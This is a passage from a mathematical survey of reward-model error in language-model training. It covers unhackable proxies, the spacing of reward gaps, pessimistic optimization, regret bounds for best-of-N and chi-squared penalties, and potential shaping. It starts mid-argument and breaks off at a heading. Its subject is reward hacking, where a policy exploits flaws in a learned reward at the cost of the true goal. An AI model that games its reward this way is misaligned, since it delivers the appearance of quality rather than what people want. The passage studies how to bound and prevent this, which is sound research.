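When the penalty is very strong, the optimal policy is approximately $\pi_0(y)\big(1 + (\hat r(y) - m)/\lambda\big)$, where $m$ is the average score under the base policy. Its true reward exceeds the base policy's by the covariance of $\hat r$ and $r^*$ divided by $\lambda$, and its KL divergence is the variance of $\hat r$ divided by $2\lambda^2$. The ratio of this gain to the gain from optimizing the true reward to the same divergence is the correlation between $\hat r$ and $r^*$ on the base policy's answers. That correlation is 0.91 for the even spacing and 0.65 for the distorted one, so slight optimization on the distorted scores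 captures about 65% of the available gain. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of changing the spacing between scores while keeping their order fixed. Suppose one answer beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. A person would find little difference between them, but under the Bradley-Terry model their rewards differ by 2.3, and with $\lambda = 1$ training raises the second answer's probability relative to the first by a factor of 10. The paper replaces the score $\hat r$ with $\log\sigma(\hat r - \hat r_{\text{ref}})$, where $\hat r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference answer. This function is increasing, so accuracy on answers to the same prompt stays the same, but the factor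 falls from 10 to 1.01.

They then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO, using either the raw or the transformed scores and several strengths of KL penalty, and had two other models judge the answers. The transformed scores gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both sets of scores order every pair identically, so accuracy cannot explain the difference, and the result is good evidence that spacing matters in practice. It is weaker evidence that the new spacing is closer to what people want, because the transformation also compresses the top of the scale, where the learned scores are probably least reliable, and that alone could explain the improvement.

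Changing the training goal can also make accuracy enough. *InfAlign* (2024) calibrates the reward by replacing each score with the answer's position among the base policy's own answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reward models that rank answers in the same order have the same calibrated reward, so a perfect ranking gives exactly the policy that the calibrated true reward would give. But training then aims for a high win rate against the base policy rather than a high expected true reward. In the example, calibration spaces A, B and C evenly, which leads to the middle row of the table whatever B's true reward is.

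### Unhackable proxies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if one policy in the set has a strictly higher value than another under the proxy but a strictly lower value under the true reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy value can never reduce the true value. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy might assign equal values to policies whose true values differ.

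One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's plan fixes which rooms it cleans, because a plan with a higher proxy value then always cleans at least as many rooms. If the robot may also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. A plan that cleans only the attic with probability one half, and otherwise cleans nothing, has a proxy value and a true value of 0.5. A plan that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. The proxy ranks the first plan higher, although its true value is lower.

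Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem includes both. A constant proxy is useless because it ranks all policies equally.

The argument is short when any mixture of two policies is itself a policy, as it is when each prompt gets one answer. If two functions are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy $\pi_+$ is best under both and some policy $\pi_-$ is worst under both. Under the true reward, any other policy $\pi$ ties with a mixture that follows $\pi_+$ with some probability $p$ and $\pi_-$ otherwise. Under the proxy, it ties with a mixture that follows $\pi_+$ with some probability $q$ and $\pi_-$ otherwise. If $p$ and $q$ differ, any mixture with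 a probability strictly between them is better than $\pi$ under one function and worse under the other, which contradicts unhackability. So $p = q$ for every policy, and the rankings are the same. In the example, "always B" has $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, and the reward model misranks it against exactly the mixtures that follow $\pi_+$ with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

For a single prompt, identical rankings of policies require $\hat r = c\,r^* + d$ with $c > 0$. A correct order leaves the spacing of the answers free, whereas a useful unhackable proxy must reproduce it exactly. (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, measure how far two reward functions are from such agreement.)

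Keeping the policy close to the base policy does not relax the condition. The theorem holds for any set of policies that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its probabilities. Skalse and colleagues apply it to nearly optimal policies and to nearly deterministic ones, and a summary on the Alignment Forum, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds policies close to a given base policy. For example, if A, B and C start with equal probabilities, moving one percentage point from B to A and another from B to C raises the average score by 0.008 and lowers the true reward by the same amount, while the KL divergence is below 0.001.

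But training won't necessarily make such a change. In the same example, the KL-optimal policy never falls below the base policy in true value, even though the two functions are hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts policies with a low proxy value and a high true value that an optimizer is unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest a weaker version that would ignore misranked pairs whose true values are within some $\varepsilon$ of each other.

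*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the original definition clearly too restrictive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the learned reward. If the reference is the base policy and the KL-penalized optimization is exact, a reward model with 100% accuracy on every prompt passes this milder test.

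### Trade-offs between prompts

With many prompts there is a further requirement. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when

$$r_1(x,y) = c\,r_2(x,y) + d(x), \qquad c > 0.$$

The constant $d$ may depend on the prompt, but $c$ must be the same for every prompt. A reward model that exactly reproduces the relative spacing of answers within each prompt can still misrank policies if it stretches the scale more on some prompts than on others.

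Their example has three prompts. One model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and the other makes minor improvements worth 0.2 each on the other two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons but is far worse overall. Whitfill and Slocum use the same idea to prove that no algorithm can always find the best available policy from data that records only which answer in each pair is better. If each of two policies is better than the other on one prompt, two people can agree about every pair of answers but disagree about which prompt matters more, and therefore about which policy is better. They supply identical data, so the algorithm returns the same policy for both people, and it is the wrong policy for one of them.

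The theorem assumes labels without noise. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, how often they prefer one answer to another reveals the size of the gap between the two. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would reject an obvious spelling mistake almost as reliably as dangerous medical advice, so the two corrections would appear about equally large. This objection is serious because more data would not help. Their argument from willingness to pay is weaker. They asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and found that the amounts did not follow a logistic distribution. But the Bradley-Terry model describes the noise in judging a given pair, not the distribution of gaps across a dataset.

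They also tested whether the size of the gap helps in training. In one experiment, a strong reward model served as the true reward and labelled pairs of stored answers. Training on the size of each gap gave a 50% higher mean true reward than training only on its sign, although the two runs also used different loss functions. In another, labellers compared two policies that differed on three prompts. Training on the order of the answers favoured the labeller's preferred policy in 83% of 401 cases, and training on stated payments did so in 90%. So order was usually enough, at least in a problem this small. Similarly, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that comparisons cannot identify the best policy exactly, but that a policy learned from them may still come close.

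### Rewards built from rankings

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards for training should have gaps proportional to the true gaps in quality, a property they call margin awareness. Their proof concerns GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. If $\hat r = c\,r^* + d$ with $c > 0$, both constants cancel, and the policy receives the same update that the true reward would give. Conversely, if each answer in a group has the same normalized score under $\hat r$ as under $r^*$, the two rewards are related in this way on that group's answers.

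The proposed method, RRC (ranking-based reward construction), doesn't secure this property. It uses a generative reward model, a language model that reads two answers and writes a judgement about which is better. Earlier methods used the probability of the verdict as a score, but this probability often collapses when the model reasons before it decides. RRC instead compares the sampled answers with one another and rewards each in proportion to its number of wins. When the comparisons are consistent, the win counts in a group of eight are 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, however good or bad the answers are. For A, B and C they are 2, 1 and 0, whether B is worth 0.9 or 0.1. A variant counts wins against a fixed set of reference answers, which gives roughly the answer's percentile among them. The gaps between percentiles match the true gaps only if the true rewards of the reference answers are spread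 evenly.

With an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a policy that reasons before answering, using RRC instead of probabilities raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended chat, from 35.8% to between 38.7% and 41.3%, depending on the variant. This suggests that evenly spaced ranks are better than badly calibrated probabilities. It doesn't test margin awareness, which would require comparing win counts with rewards whose gaps are known to be correct.

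GRPO's normalization also has a drawback that the proof doesn't cover. It divides by the standard deviation separately for each prompt, which removes the differences in scale between prompts that Whitfill and Slocum want to preserve. Suppose that training samples one good and one bad answer to each of two questions, and that their true rewards are 100 apart for a medical question and 0.2 apart for a question of style. After normalization, the scores are +1 and −1 for both questions, even when GRPO trains on the true reward.

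## Bounds from average reward error and coverage

A perfect ranking of answers can misrank policies because it leaves the gaps between scores free. Most regret theorems therefore assume something about the scores themselves. For a fixed prompt, let $h(y) = \hat r(y) - r^*(y)$ be the error in the score of answer $y$. The usual assumption is that the squared error is small on average over the base policy's answers:

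$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[h(y)^2\big].$$

Neither high accuracy nor a small $\varepsilon$ implies the other. A reward model that doubles every true reward has perfect accuracy and a large $\varepsilon$. If all true rewards lie between 0.50 and 0.51, a reward model that picks scores in that range at random has 50% accuracy, but its $\varepsilon$ is below 0.01. Its ranking errors lose little reward, as they do whenever $\varepsilon$ is small. The true gap in a misordered pair is at most the error in the score difference, which for two independent draws averages at most $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. So best-of-2 under the reward model loses at most $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ on average compared with best-of-2 under the true reward, whatever the range of the true reward.

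Comparisons don't determine the overall level of a prompt's scores, and no method's choice depends on that level. We can therefore subtract the best constant first, which makes $\varepsilon^2$ the variance of $h$.

### From preference labels to squared error

The log loss used to train reward models controls this kind of error, at least in simple cases. Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a linear function of $d$ known features, such as the last-layer activations of a pretrained model, and that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum-likelihood reward model then satisfies

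$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\big(\hat r(x_i,y_i^w)-\hat r(x_i,y_i^l)\big)-\big(r^*(x_i,y_i^w)-r^*(x_i,y_i^l)\big)\Big]^2\;\le\; C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}$$

for a constant $C$. The left-hand side is the average squared error in the reward differences that labellers judged. If each pair consists of two independent draws from the base policy, and there are many more pairs than features, this is roughly twice the variance of $h$. If the pairs come from other models, the bound concerns those models' answers instead.

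InstructGPT's developers split each ranking of K answers into pairs. The same bound holds for that procedure, where $n$ is the number of rankings. Zhu and colleagues show that with a lot of data, fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient than splitting it into pairs. It also had a smaller error in their simulations with K = 4 and K = 9, and the advantage was larger for K = 9.

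The constant $\gamma$ depends on the range of the rewards. If $D$ is the largest difference between two rewards that the model allows, then

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2+\exp(D)+\exp(-D)},$$

which is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at a difference of $D$. (The lemma as printed uses half the largest difference, but the later theorem on rankings uses all of it, as the argument requires.) Raising $D$ from 2 to 5 makes $1/\gamma^2$ about 250 times as large, and the bound then requires 250 times as many comparisons. The usual large-sample formula for maximum likelihood contains $1/\gamma$ instead of $1/\gamma^2$, which would reduce the factor to 16, but this still grows exponentially with $D$.

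Wide reward gaps are hard to measure because the better answer wins nearly every comparison. It wins 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% when the gap is 6. Telling these two gaps apart takes about sixty times as many comparisons as telling a gap of 0 from a gap of 1. A reward model trained on comparisons is therefore likely to have its largest errors in the gap between acceptable and terrible answers, where errors can also increase regret the most.

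### Where maximum likelihood fails

Maximizing the scores can produce a poor policy even when the average error on the compared pairs is small. Zhu and colleagues construct a linear problem with four answers in which the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one.

In a smaller example, answer a has a true reward of 1, while b and c have 0. Labellers compare a with b 9,999 times and b with c once, and the reward model may give scores between −3 and 3. With probability one half, c wins its only comparison. The likelihood is then highest when c's lead over b is as large as possible, so the reward model scores c at 3, b at −3 and a at about −2. The lead of c is wrong by 6, but this adds only 36/10,000 = 0.0036 to the average squared error, and the reward model still orders 99.99% of the compared pairs correctly.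 Yet a maximizer picks c, which gives a regret of 1. Because this happens with probability one half, the expected regret is about 0.5, and more comparisons between a and b would not reduce it.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest value compatible with the data. Their method keeps every reward function whose reward differences on the compared pairs are close enough to those of the maximum-likelihood estimate. It then scores each policy by its worst average reward in that set, relative to a fixed reference, and picks the policy with the highest score. In the example, let b be the reference. The data determine a's lead over b almost exactly, so a's worst case is close to 1. With high probability the set contains the true reward function, in which case c's worst case is at most 0 and the method picks a.

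The general argument takes one line. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the worst-case value of a policy and $W(\pi)$ its margin of error, so that the estimated value minus $W(\pi)$ equals $\hat J(\pi)$. If the true reward is in the set, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi_c)\;\ge\;J(\pi_c)-2W(\pi_c).$$

The regret is at most twice the margin of error for the comparison policy. This holds however little the data show about other policies, because the method avoids policies whose value is uncertain. A plain maximizer lacks this protection because it tends to select answers with badly inflated scores.

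The margin $W(\pi_c)$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, with a coefficient that is larger when the comparisons contain little information about the comparison policy's answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor over all problems with the same coefficient. They simulated their four-answer problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times at each size. As the number of comparisons grew, the maximum-likelihood estimate's error on the compared pairs shrank but its policy stayed poor, while the pessimistic policy's regret fell.

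This method does not carry over directly to neural networks, because their set of plausible reward functions is hard to compute. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the base policy plays a similar role by keeping the policy near answers that the data cover, but this is only partly right.

### Moving an error bound to a new policy

To see what such a penalty has to control, suppose that $\varepsilon$ is known and a new policy $\pi$ gives some answers more often than the base policy does. Its average score error is

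$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|h(y)| = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,|h(y)|\right].$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the square root of the product of the average squares. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|h(y)|\;\le\;\sqrt{C^\pi\,\varepsilon^2},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

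The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ is 1 when $\pi$ is the base policy, 100 when $\pi$ draws at random from the base policy's top 1% of answers, and $1/p$ when $\pi$ always gives one answer that has probability $p$ under the base policy. A high coefficient means poor coverage. The inequality is exact when the errors are largest where $\pi$ most exceeds the base policy, and optimization tends to produce this pattern.

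The regret against a comparison policy $\pi_c$ splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[r^*-\hat r]+\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r-r^*].$$

The middle part is zero or negative if $\pi$ has at least as high an average score as $\pi_c$. The regret is then at most

$$\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}\varepsilon^2}+\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}.$$

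The first term is the loss from underrating the comparison policy's answers, and the second is the loss from overrating the new policy's answers. Stronger optimization doesn't change the first term but usually raises the second.

Squared error, like accuracy, is averaged over the base policy's answers, so rare mistakes barely affect it. A terrible answer that appears once in two million draws, overrated by 1, gives an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.0007. A maximizer that always returns this answer has a coverage coefficient of two million, and the bound on its error is 1. The theorems avoid such failures by limiting how far the policy can move from the base policy. They use squared error because, once coverage is limited, a small $\varepsilon$ guarantees a small regret, whereas even perfect accuracy does not rule out regret from distorted gaps between rewards.

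### The least regret that any method can guarantee

Huang and colleagues study methods that draw answers from the base policy, see their scores and probabilities, and return one answer. They prove that for any base policy and any such method, and for any $C\ge16$ that some policy's coverage coefficient reaches, there is a problem with root error $\varepsilon$ and a comparison policy with a coefficient of at most $C$ on which the regret is at least

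$$\frac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is 0.125. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, the method therefore has no guarantee of regret below an eighth of that range, even with unlimited computation.

Here is a simple problem with the same numbers. The base policy gives 100 answers equally often, and the reward model scores them all 0. One answer has a true reward of 0.5 and the others are worth 0. The squared error is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so $\varepsilon=0.05$. The comparison policy always gives the good answer, and its coverage coefficient is 100. Since the scores contain no hint about which answer is good, a method returns it at most 1% of the time for at least one choice of the good answer. The regret is then at least 0.495, almost the whole of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}=0.5$. (The published proof covers every base policy, which costs a factor of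 up to four, but it also lets the true reward go below zero, outside the range that the paper assumes. This example stays within the range.)

The reward model in the example is useless, but its accuracy is 98% if a tie under both functions counts as correct, because two random draws are usually both worth 0.

### Best-of-N between too few and too many samples

Best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by at most N, so its coverage coefficient is at most N. (Without ties it is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about N/2.) Overrated answers can therefore add at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ to its regret. Best-of-N under the true reward has the same coverage limit, so the regret against it is at most $2\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. This bound grows with N much more slowly than the elementary bound from pairwise error, which is proportional to $N(N-1)/2$.

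Against a more ambitious comparison policy there is a second cost, because N draws may not include an answer as good as that policy would give. Huang and colleagues prove that if the true reward lies between 0 and $R$, and N is at least a constant times $C^{\pi_c}\log(R/\varepsilon)$, the regret is at most a constant times

$$R\,\frac{C^{\pi_c}\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof compares best-of-N with a hypothetical procedure that uses the same N draws and accepts an answer $y$ with probability $\pi_c(y)/(M\pi_0(y))$, or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. An accepted answer is distributed almost as if it were drawn from $\pi_c$. The distortion comes only from answers that $\pi_c$ gives more than $M$ times as often as the base policy, and these make up at most a share $C^{\pi_c}/M$ of $\pi_c$'s answers. Each draw is accepted with probability roughly $1/M$, so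 N must be several times $M$ to make an acceptance likely. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring draw, which scores at least as high as the accepted answer. The remaining error is the difference between scores and true rewards, which Cauchy-Schwarz bounds.

The table shows how the two terms trade off when $R=1$, $C^{\pi_c}=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$. It leaves out the logarithm and sets the constants to 1, so only the pattern is meaningful.

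| N | Missing good answers | Overrated answers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 700 | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The best N is proportional to $(R\,C^{\pi_c}/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, apart from the logarithm, and gives a regret bound of about $(R\,C^{\pi_c}\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. This bound scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, so reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 reduces it by only a factor of 100, while the lower bound for all methods falls by a factor of 1,000.

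Regret can actually grow with N, as the rising term suggests. Suppose the terrible answer in the earlier example, which appears in 1% of draws, scores only slightly above the others. Then $\varepsilon$ is about 0.1, so the term is 1 at N = 100, and the actual loss is 0.63. Huang and colleagues prove, up to logarithmic factors, that for any given large N, the regret of best-of-N is at least $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ on some problem. They also prove that for every N, it is at least $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ on some problem with good average coverage. As stated, this second result lets the hard problem depend on N. It shows that no rule that sets N from $C^{\pi_c}$ and $\varepsilon$ alone can always reach the lower bound, but a developer who tunes N on the actual task with access to true rewards could still reach it.

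Best-of-N does better if no answer is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the base policy. Let $C_\infty$ be the largest ratio $\pi_c(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over all answers. When $N \ge C_\infty$, the first term of the bound becomes $R\exp(-N/C_\infty)$, which falls exponentially instead of as $1/N$. With N a little above $C_\infty$, the regret is then at most about $\sqrt{C_\infty\varepsilon^2}$, again ignoring a logarithmic factor.

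But $C_\infty$ can be far larger than the average coefficient $C^{\pi_c}$. Suppose the comparison policy behaves like the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives one particular answer, which the base policy gives once in a million draws. Then $C^{\pi_c}$ is about 101 and $C_\infty$ is about 10,000. The two are equal when the comparison policy is the base policy restricted to some set of answers, such as the correct answers to a math problem.

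### A penalty on coverage

Best-of-N has a single setting, N, which determines both how many candidates it sees and how hard it optimizes. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\beta\cdot\tfrac12\big(C^\pi-1\big).$$

The quantity $\tfrac12(C^\pi-1)$ is their version of the chi-squared divergence between $\pi$ and the base policy, so the penalty charges for poor coverage directly. A short calculation shows why this works. Because $\pi$ maximizes the penalized score, its average score falls short of the comparison policy's by at most $\tfrac\beta2(C^{\pi_c}-C^\pi)$. Its own answers may be overrated by $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}$, which is at most $\tfrac\beta2C^\pi+\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$. When we add these to the loss from underrating the comparison policy, $C^\pi$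 cancels:

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\beta}{2}C^{\pi_c}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}}$ gives a regret of at most $2\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}\varepsilon^2}$, which is within a factor of eight of the lower bound. For the numbers in the table, this bound is 0.006, compared with 0.041 for the best N. As with Zhu and colleagues' method, only the coverage of the comparison policy matters.

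A KL penalty cannot do the same, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and still have very poor coverage. Consider a policy that behaves like the base policy 90% of the time and otherwise gives an answer that the base policy gives once in a million draws. Its KL divergence from the base policy is about 1.1, roughly the same as for best-of-7, but its coverage coefficient is 10,000, compared with less than 4 for best-of-7. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in some cases, the KL-penalized optimum fails to meet the guarantee above at any penalty strength. So the penalty used in RLHF discourages moves into unfamiliar territory, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, but it penalizes rare answers with high scores too weakly.

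The difference also shows in the form of the optimal policy. Under a KL penalty, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. Under the chi-squared penalty it grows linearly:

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\cdot\max\left\{0,\frac{\hat r(y)-t}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The threshold $t$ is set so that the probabilities sum to one, and answers that score below it get probability zero. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and both penalties have a coefficient of 0.1, optimization under the KL penalty can raise one answer's probability relative to another's by a factor of up to about 22,000, while under the chi-squared penalty it can multiply an answer's probability by at most 11.

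Suppose the reward model scores the terrible answer 1.1 and all the others 1. With $\beta=0.11$, the threshold is 0.891 and the policy gives the terrible answer 1.9% of the time, far less often than best-of-100 does.

To draw from this policy without any training, InferenceTimePessimism samples N answers and finds the threshold at which the multipliers average 1 over the sample, which requires little more than sorting the scores. It then goes through a set of draws, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first accepted answer. The number of draws needed is roughly $R/\beta$, apart from a logarithm. Drawing more answers only makes the procedure follow the target policy more closely, so the guarantee holds for every larger N. (The performance may still decline with N if it starts out better than the guarantee, but not below it.)

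Developers must also choose a second parameter, $\beta$, whose best value depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the comparison policy's coverage, and they know neither. Huang and colleagues prove that any method needs at least about $1/\varepsilon$ draws to reach the lower bound, which is more than the roughly $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ draws best-of-N needs to reach its own, weaker optimum.

### Results on grade-school mathematics

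Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of short mathematics problems where the true reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For each problem they sampled about 20,000 answers from a base policy and ran both methods on random subsets of those answers. They used four reward models, the smallest of which was OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage change in the share of correct answers, relative to the base policy, for two of the base policies they used. Best-of-N used N = 8,192, and the pessimistic method used the same budget with the best value of $\beta$.

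| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the OASST reward model, best-of-N made the answers worse than no selection, and the pessimistic method prevented this. As N increased with this reward model, the share of correct answers under best-of-N first rose and then fell, as the bound predicts, but the share under the pessimistic method did not fall.

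With the two strongest reward models, however, best-of-N matched or beat the pessimistic method, even though the comparison favoured the pessimistic method by tuning its $\beta$ while keeping N fixed. For Mistral-7B with ARMO-RM, best-of-N was ahead by far more than the standard errors of about 2 points. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well as their method. They attribute this to the yes-or-no true reward, for which the average and the largest coverage ratio coincide and best-of-N is nearly optimal in theory.

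Another possible reason is that the reward model's errors were sometimes harmless. For one problem that the researchers plotted, ARMO-RM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so a large enough N always selects a correct answer, no matter how large the squared error is. Given coverage, a small $\varepsilon$ is therefore sufficient for low regret but not necessary, and a method designed for the worst errors of a given size gives up some reward when the actual errors are harmless. The researchers also tried AlpacaEval 2, where the true reward has more than two levels, but the results were too noisy to distinguish the methods.

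### Fitting the reward where the policy will go

The theorems above take $\varepsilon$ under the base policy as given and restrict the policy. A developer could instead try to make the reward model accurate on the answers that the optimized policy will give. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyse this approach for KL-penalized training in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. They measure success by the true reward of the policy that exact optimization produces, and point out that a small error under the base policy does not control that reward on its own.

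Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the optimal policy for the true reward with penalty coefficient $\lambda$, and $\hat\pi_\lambda$ the optimal policy for the learned reward. Suppose that training fits the reward model on answers from a distribution $\nu$, and that the true reward lies between $-M$ and $M$. A lemma then gives

$$\big|J(\pi_\lambda)-J(\hat\pi_\lambda)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2M}{\lambda}\,K\,\min_c\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\big[(h(y)-c)^2\big]}.$$

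The proof changes the reward gradually from the true one to the learned one and follows the optimal policy along the way. Along this path, the policy's true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance of $r^*$ and $h$ under the current policy, divided by $\lambda$. Cauchy-Schwarz bounds this covariance in terms of the squared error under $\nu$. The factor $K$ is the square root of the coverage coefficient, with $\nu$ in place of the base policy, averaged over the policies along the path. The constant $c$ again removes any uniform shift in the scores.

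Training on the base policy's answers makes $K$ large when $\lambda$ is small, because the optimal policies are then far from the base policy. Higuchi and colleagues therefore weight each training example by $\exp(y_{\text{label}}/\lambda)$, where $y_{\text{label}}$ is its noisy reward label. This makes $\nu$ the optimal policy for the true reward, so $K$ stays close to 1 as long as the learned policy is similar to it. But with $\lambda=0.1$, an example whose label is higher by 1 gets about 22,000 times as much weight, so a few examples determine the fit.

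They work out the consequences in a simplified model in which each prompt-answer pair is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers and the true reward depends on a single hidden direction. A two-layer network first learns the direction and then fits its output weights. Learning the direction works at any penalty coefficient above a threshold that does not grow with the dimension, so they suggest using a larger coefficient for this step and lowering it to fit the output weights.

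In the resulting bound, the sampling error falls only as the fourth root of the number of examples. If the true reward has an ordinary quadratic peak, the error also grows as $\lambda^{-11/8}$. Halving $\lambda$ then requires about 45 times as many examples to keep this term constant, even if $K$ does not change. Using a larger coefficient than intended lowers the true reward by about half the difference between the two coefficients, if both are small. A developer with little data should therefore penalize more strongly than one with a lot. Higuchi and colleagues recommend the coefficient that loses the least true reward while keeping the learning error below a chosen tolerance.

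A more practical version takes the weights from an earlier reward model instead of the labels. If that model overrates some region, the new fit concentrates there and gives too little weight to the answers that matter, and the bound gains a factor that may grow as a power of $1/\lambda$. Because this is an upper bound, the added factor weakens the guarantee but does not imply that regret rises. The analysis also assumes numerical reward labels. Preference data contain only comparisons, so a developer would first need reward estimates to compute the weights, and the errors in those estimates would be largest for wide reward gaps, which comparisons measure worst.

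## Distances between reward functions that bound regret

Squared error treats some harmless differences between reward functions, such as doubling every score, as errors. Researchers have therefore looked for a distance that is zero for these differences and guarantees low regret when it is small. Most of this work concerns robots and simulated games, where an agent takes many actions in a row. A language model that gives one answer to a prompt is the special case with a single action.

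### Changes that leave the ranking of policies intact

The usual model of a task with many actions is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function $\tau$, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives a number for each transition. The value of a policy is its expected total reward,

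$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Three kinds of change to $R$ never affect which of two policies has the higher value. One is multiplication by a positive constant. Another is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues studied in 1999. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

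$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and a robot's potential is 0 at the start and 5 halfway to its goal. Walking halfway earns an extra 4.5. Walking back costs 5 one step later, which is also worth 4.5 after discounting, so the round trip earns nothing. Over an endless run, the extra rewards always add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Engineers use shaping to reward progress early without changing which policy is best.

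The remaining change redistributes reward over next states. If an action leads to each of two states half the time, rewards of 1 and 0 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 0 and 1, or of 0.5 and 0.5. Only this average affects a policy's value, so a transition that never happens can have any reward.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that this list is complete. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. For a language model that gives one answer per prompt, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. Shaping then adds the same constant to every score for a given prompt, and redistribution doesn't change the reward for anything that can occur. The two reward functions can therefore differ only by a constant for each prompt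 and a single scale shared by all prompts, which is the condition Whitfill and Slocum found.

### EPIC

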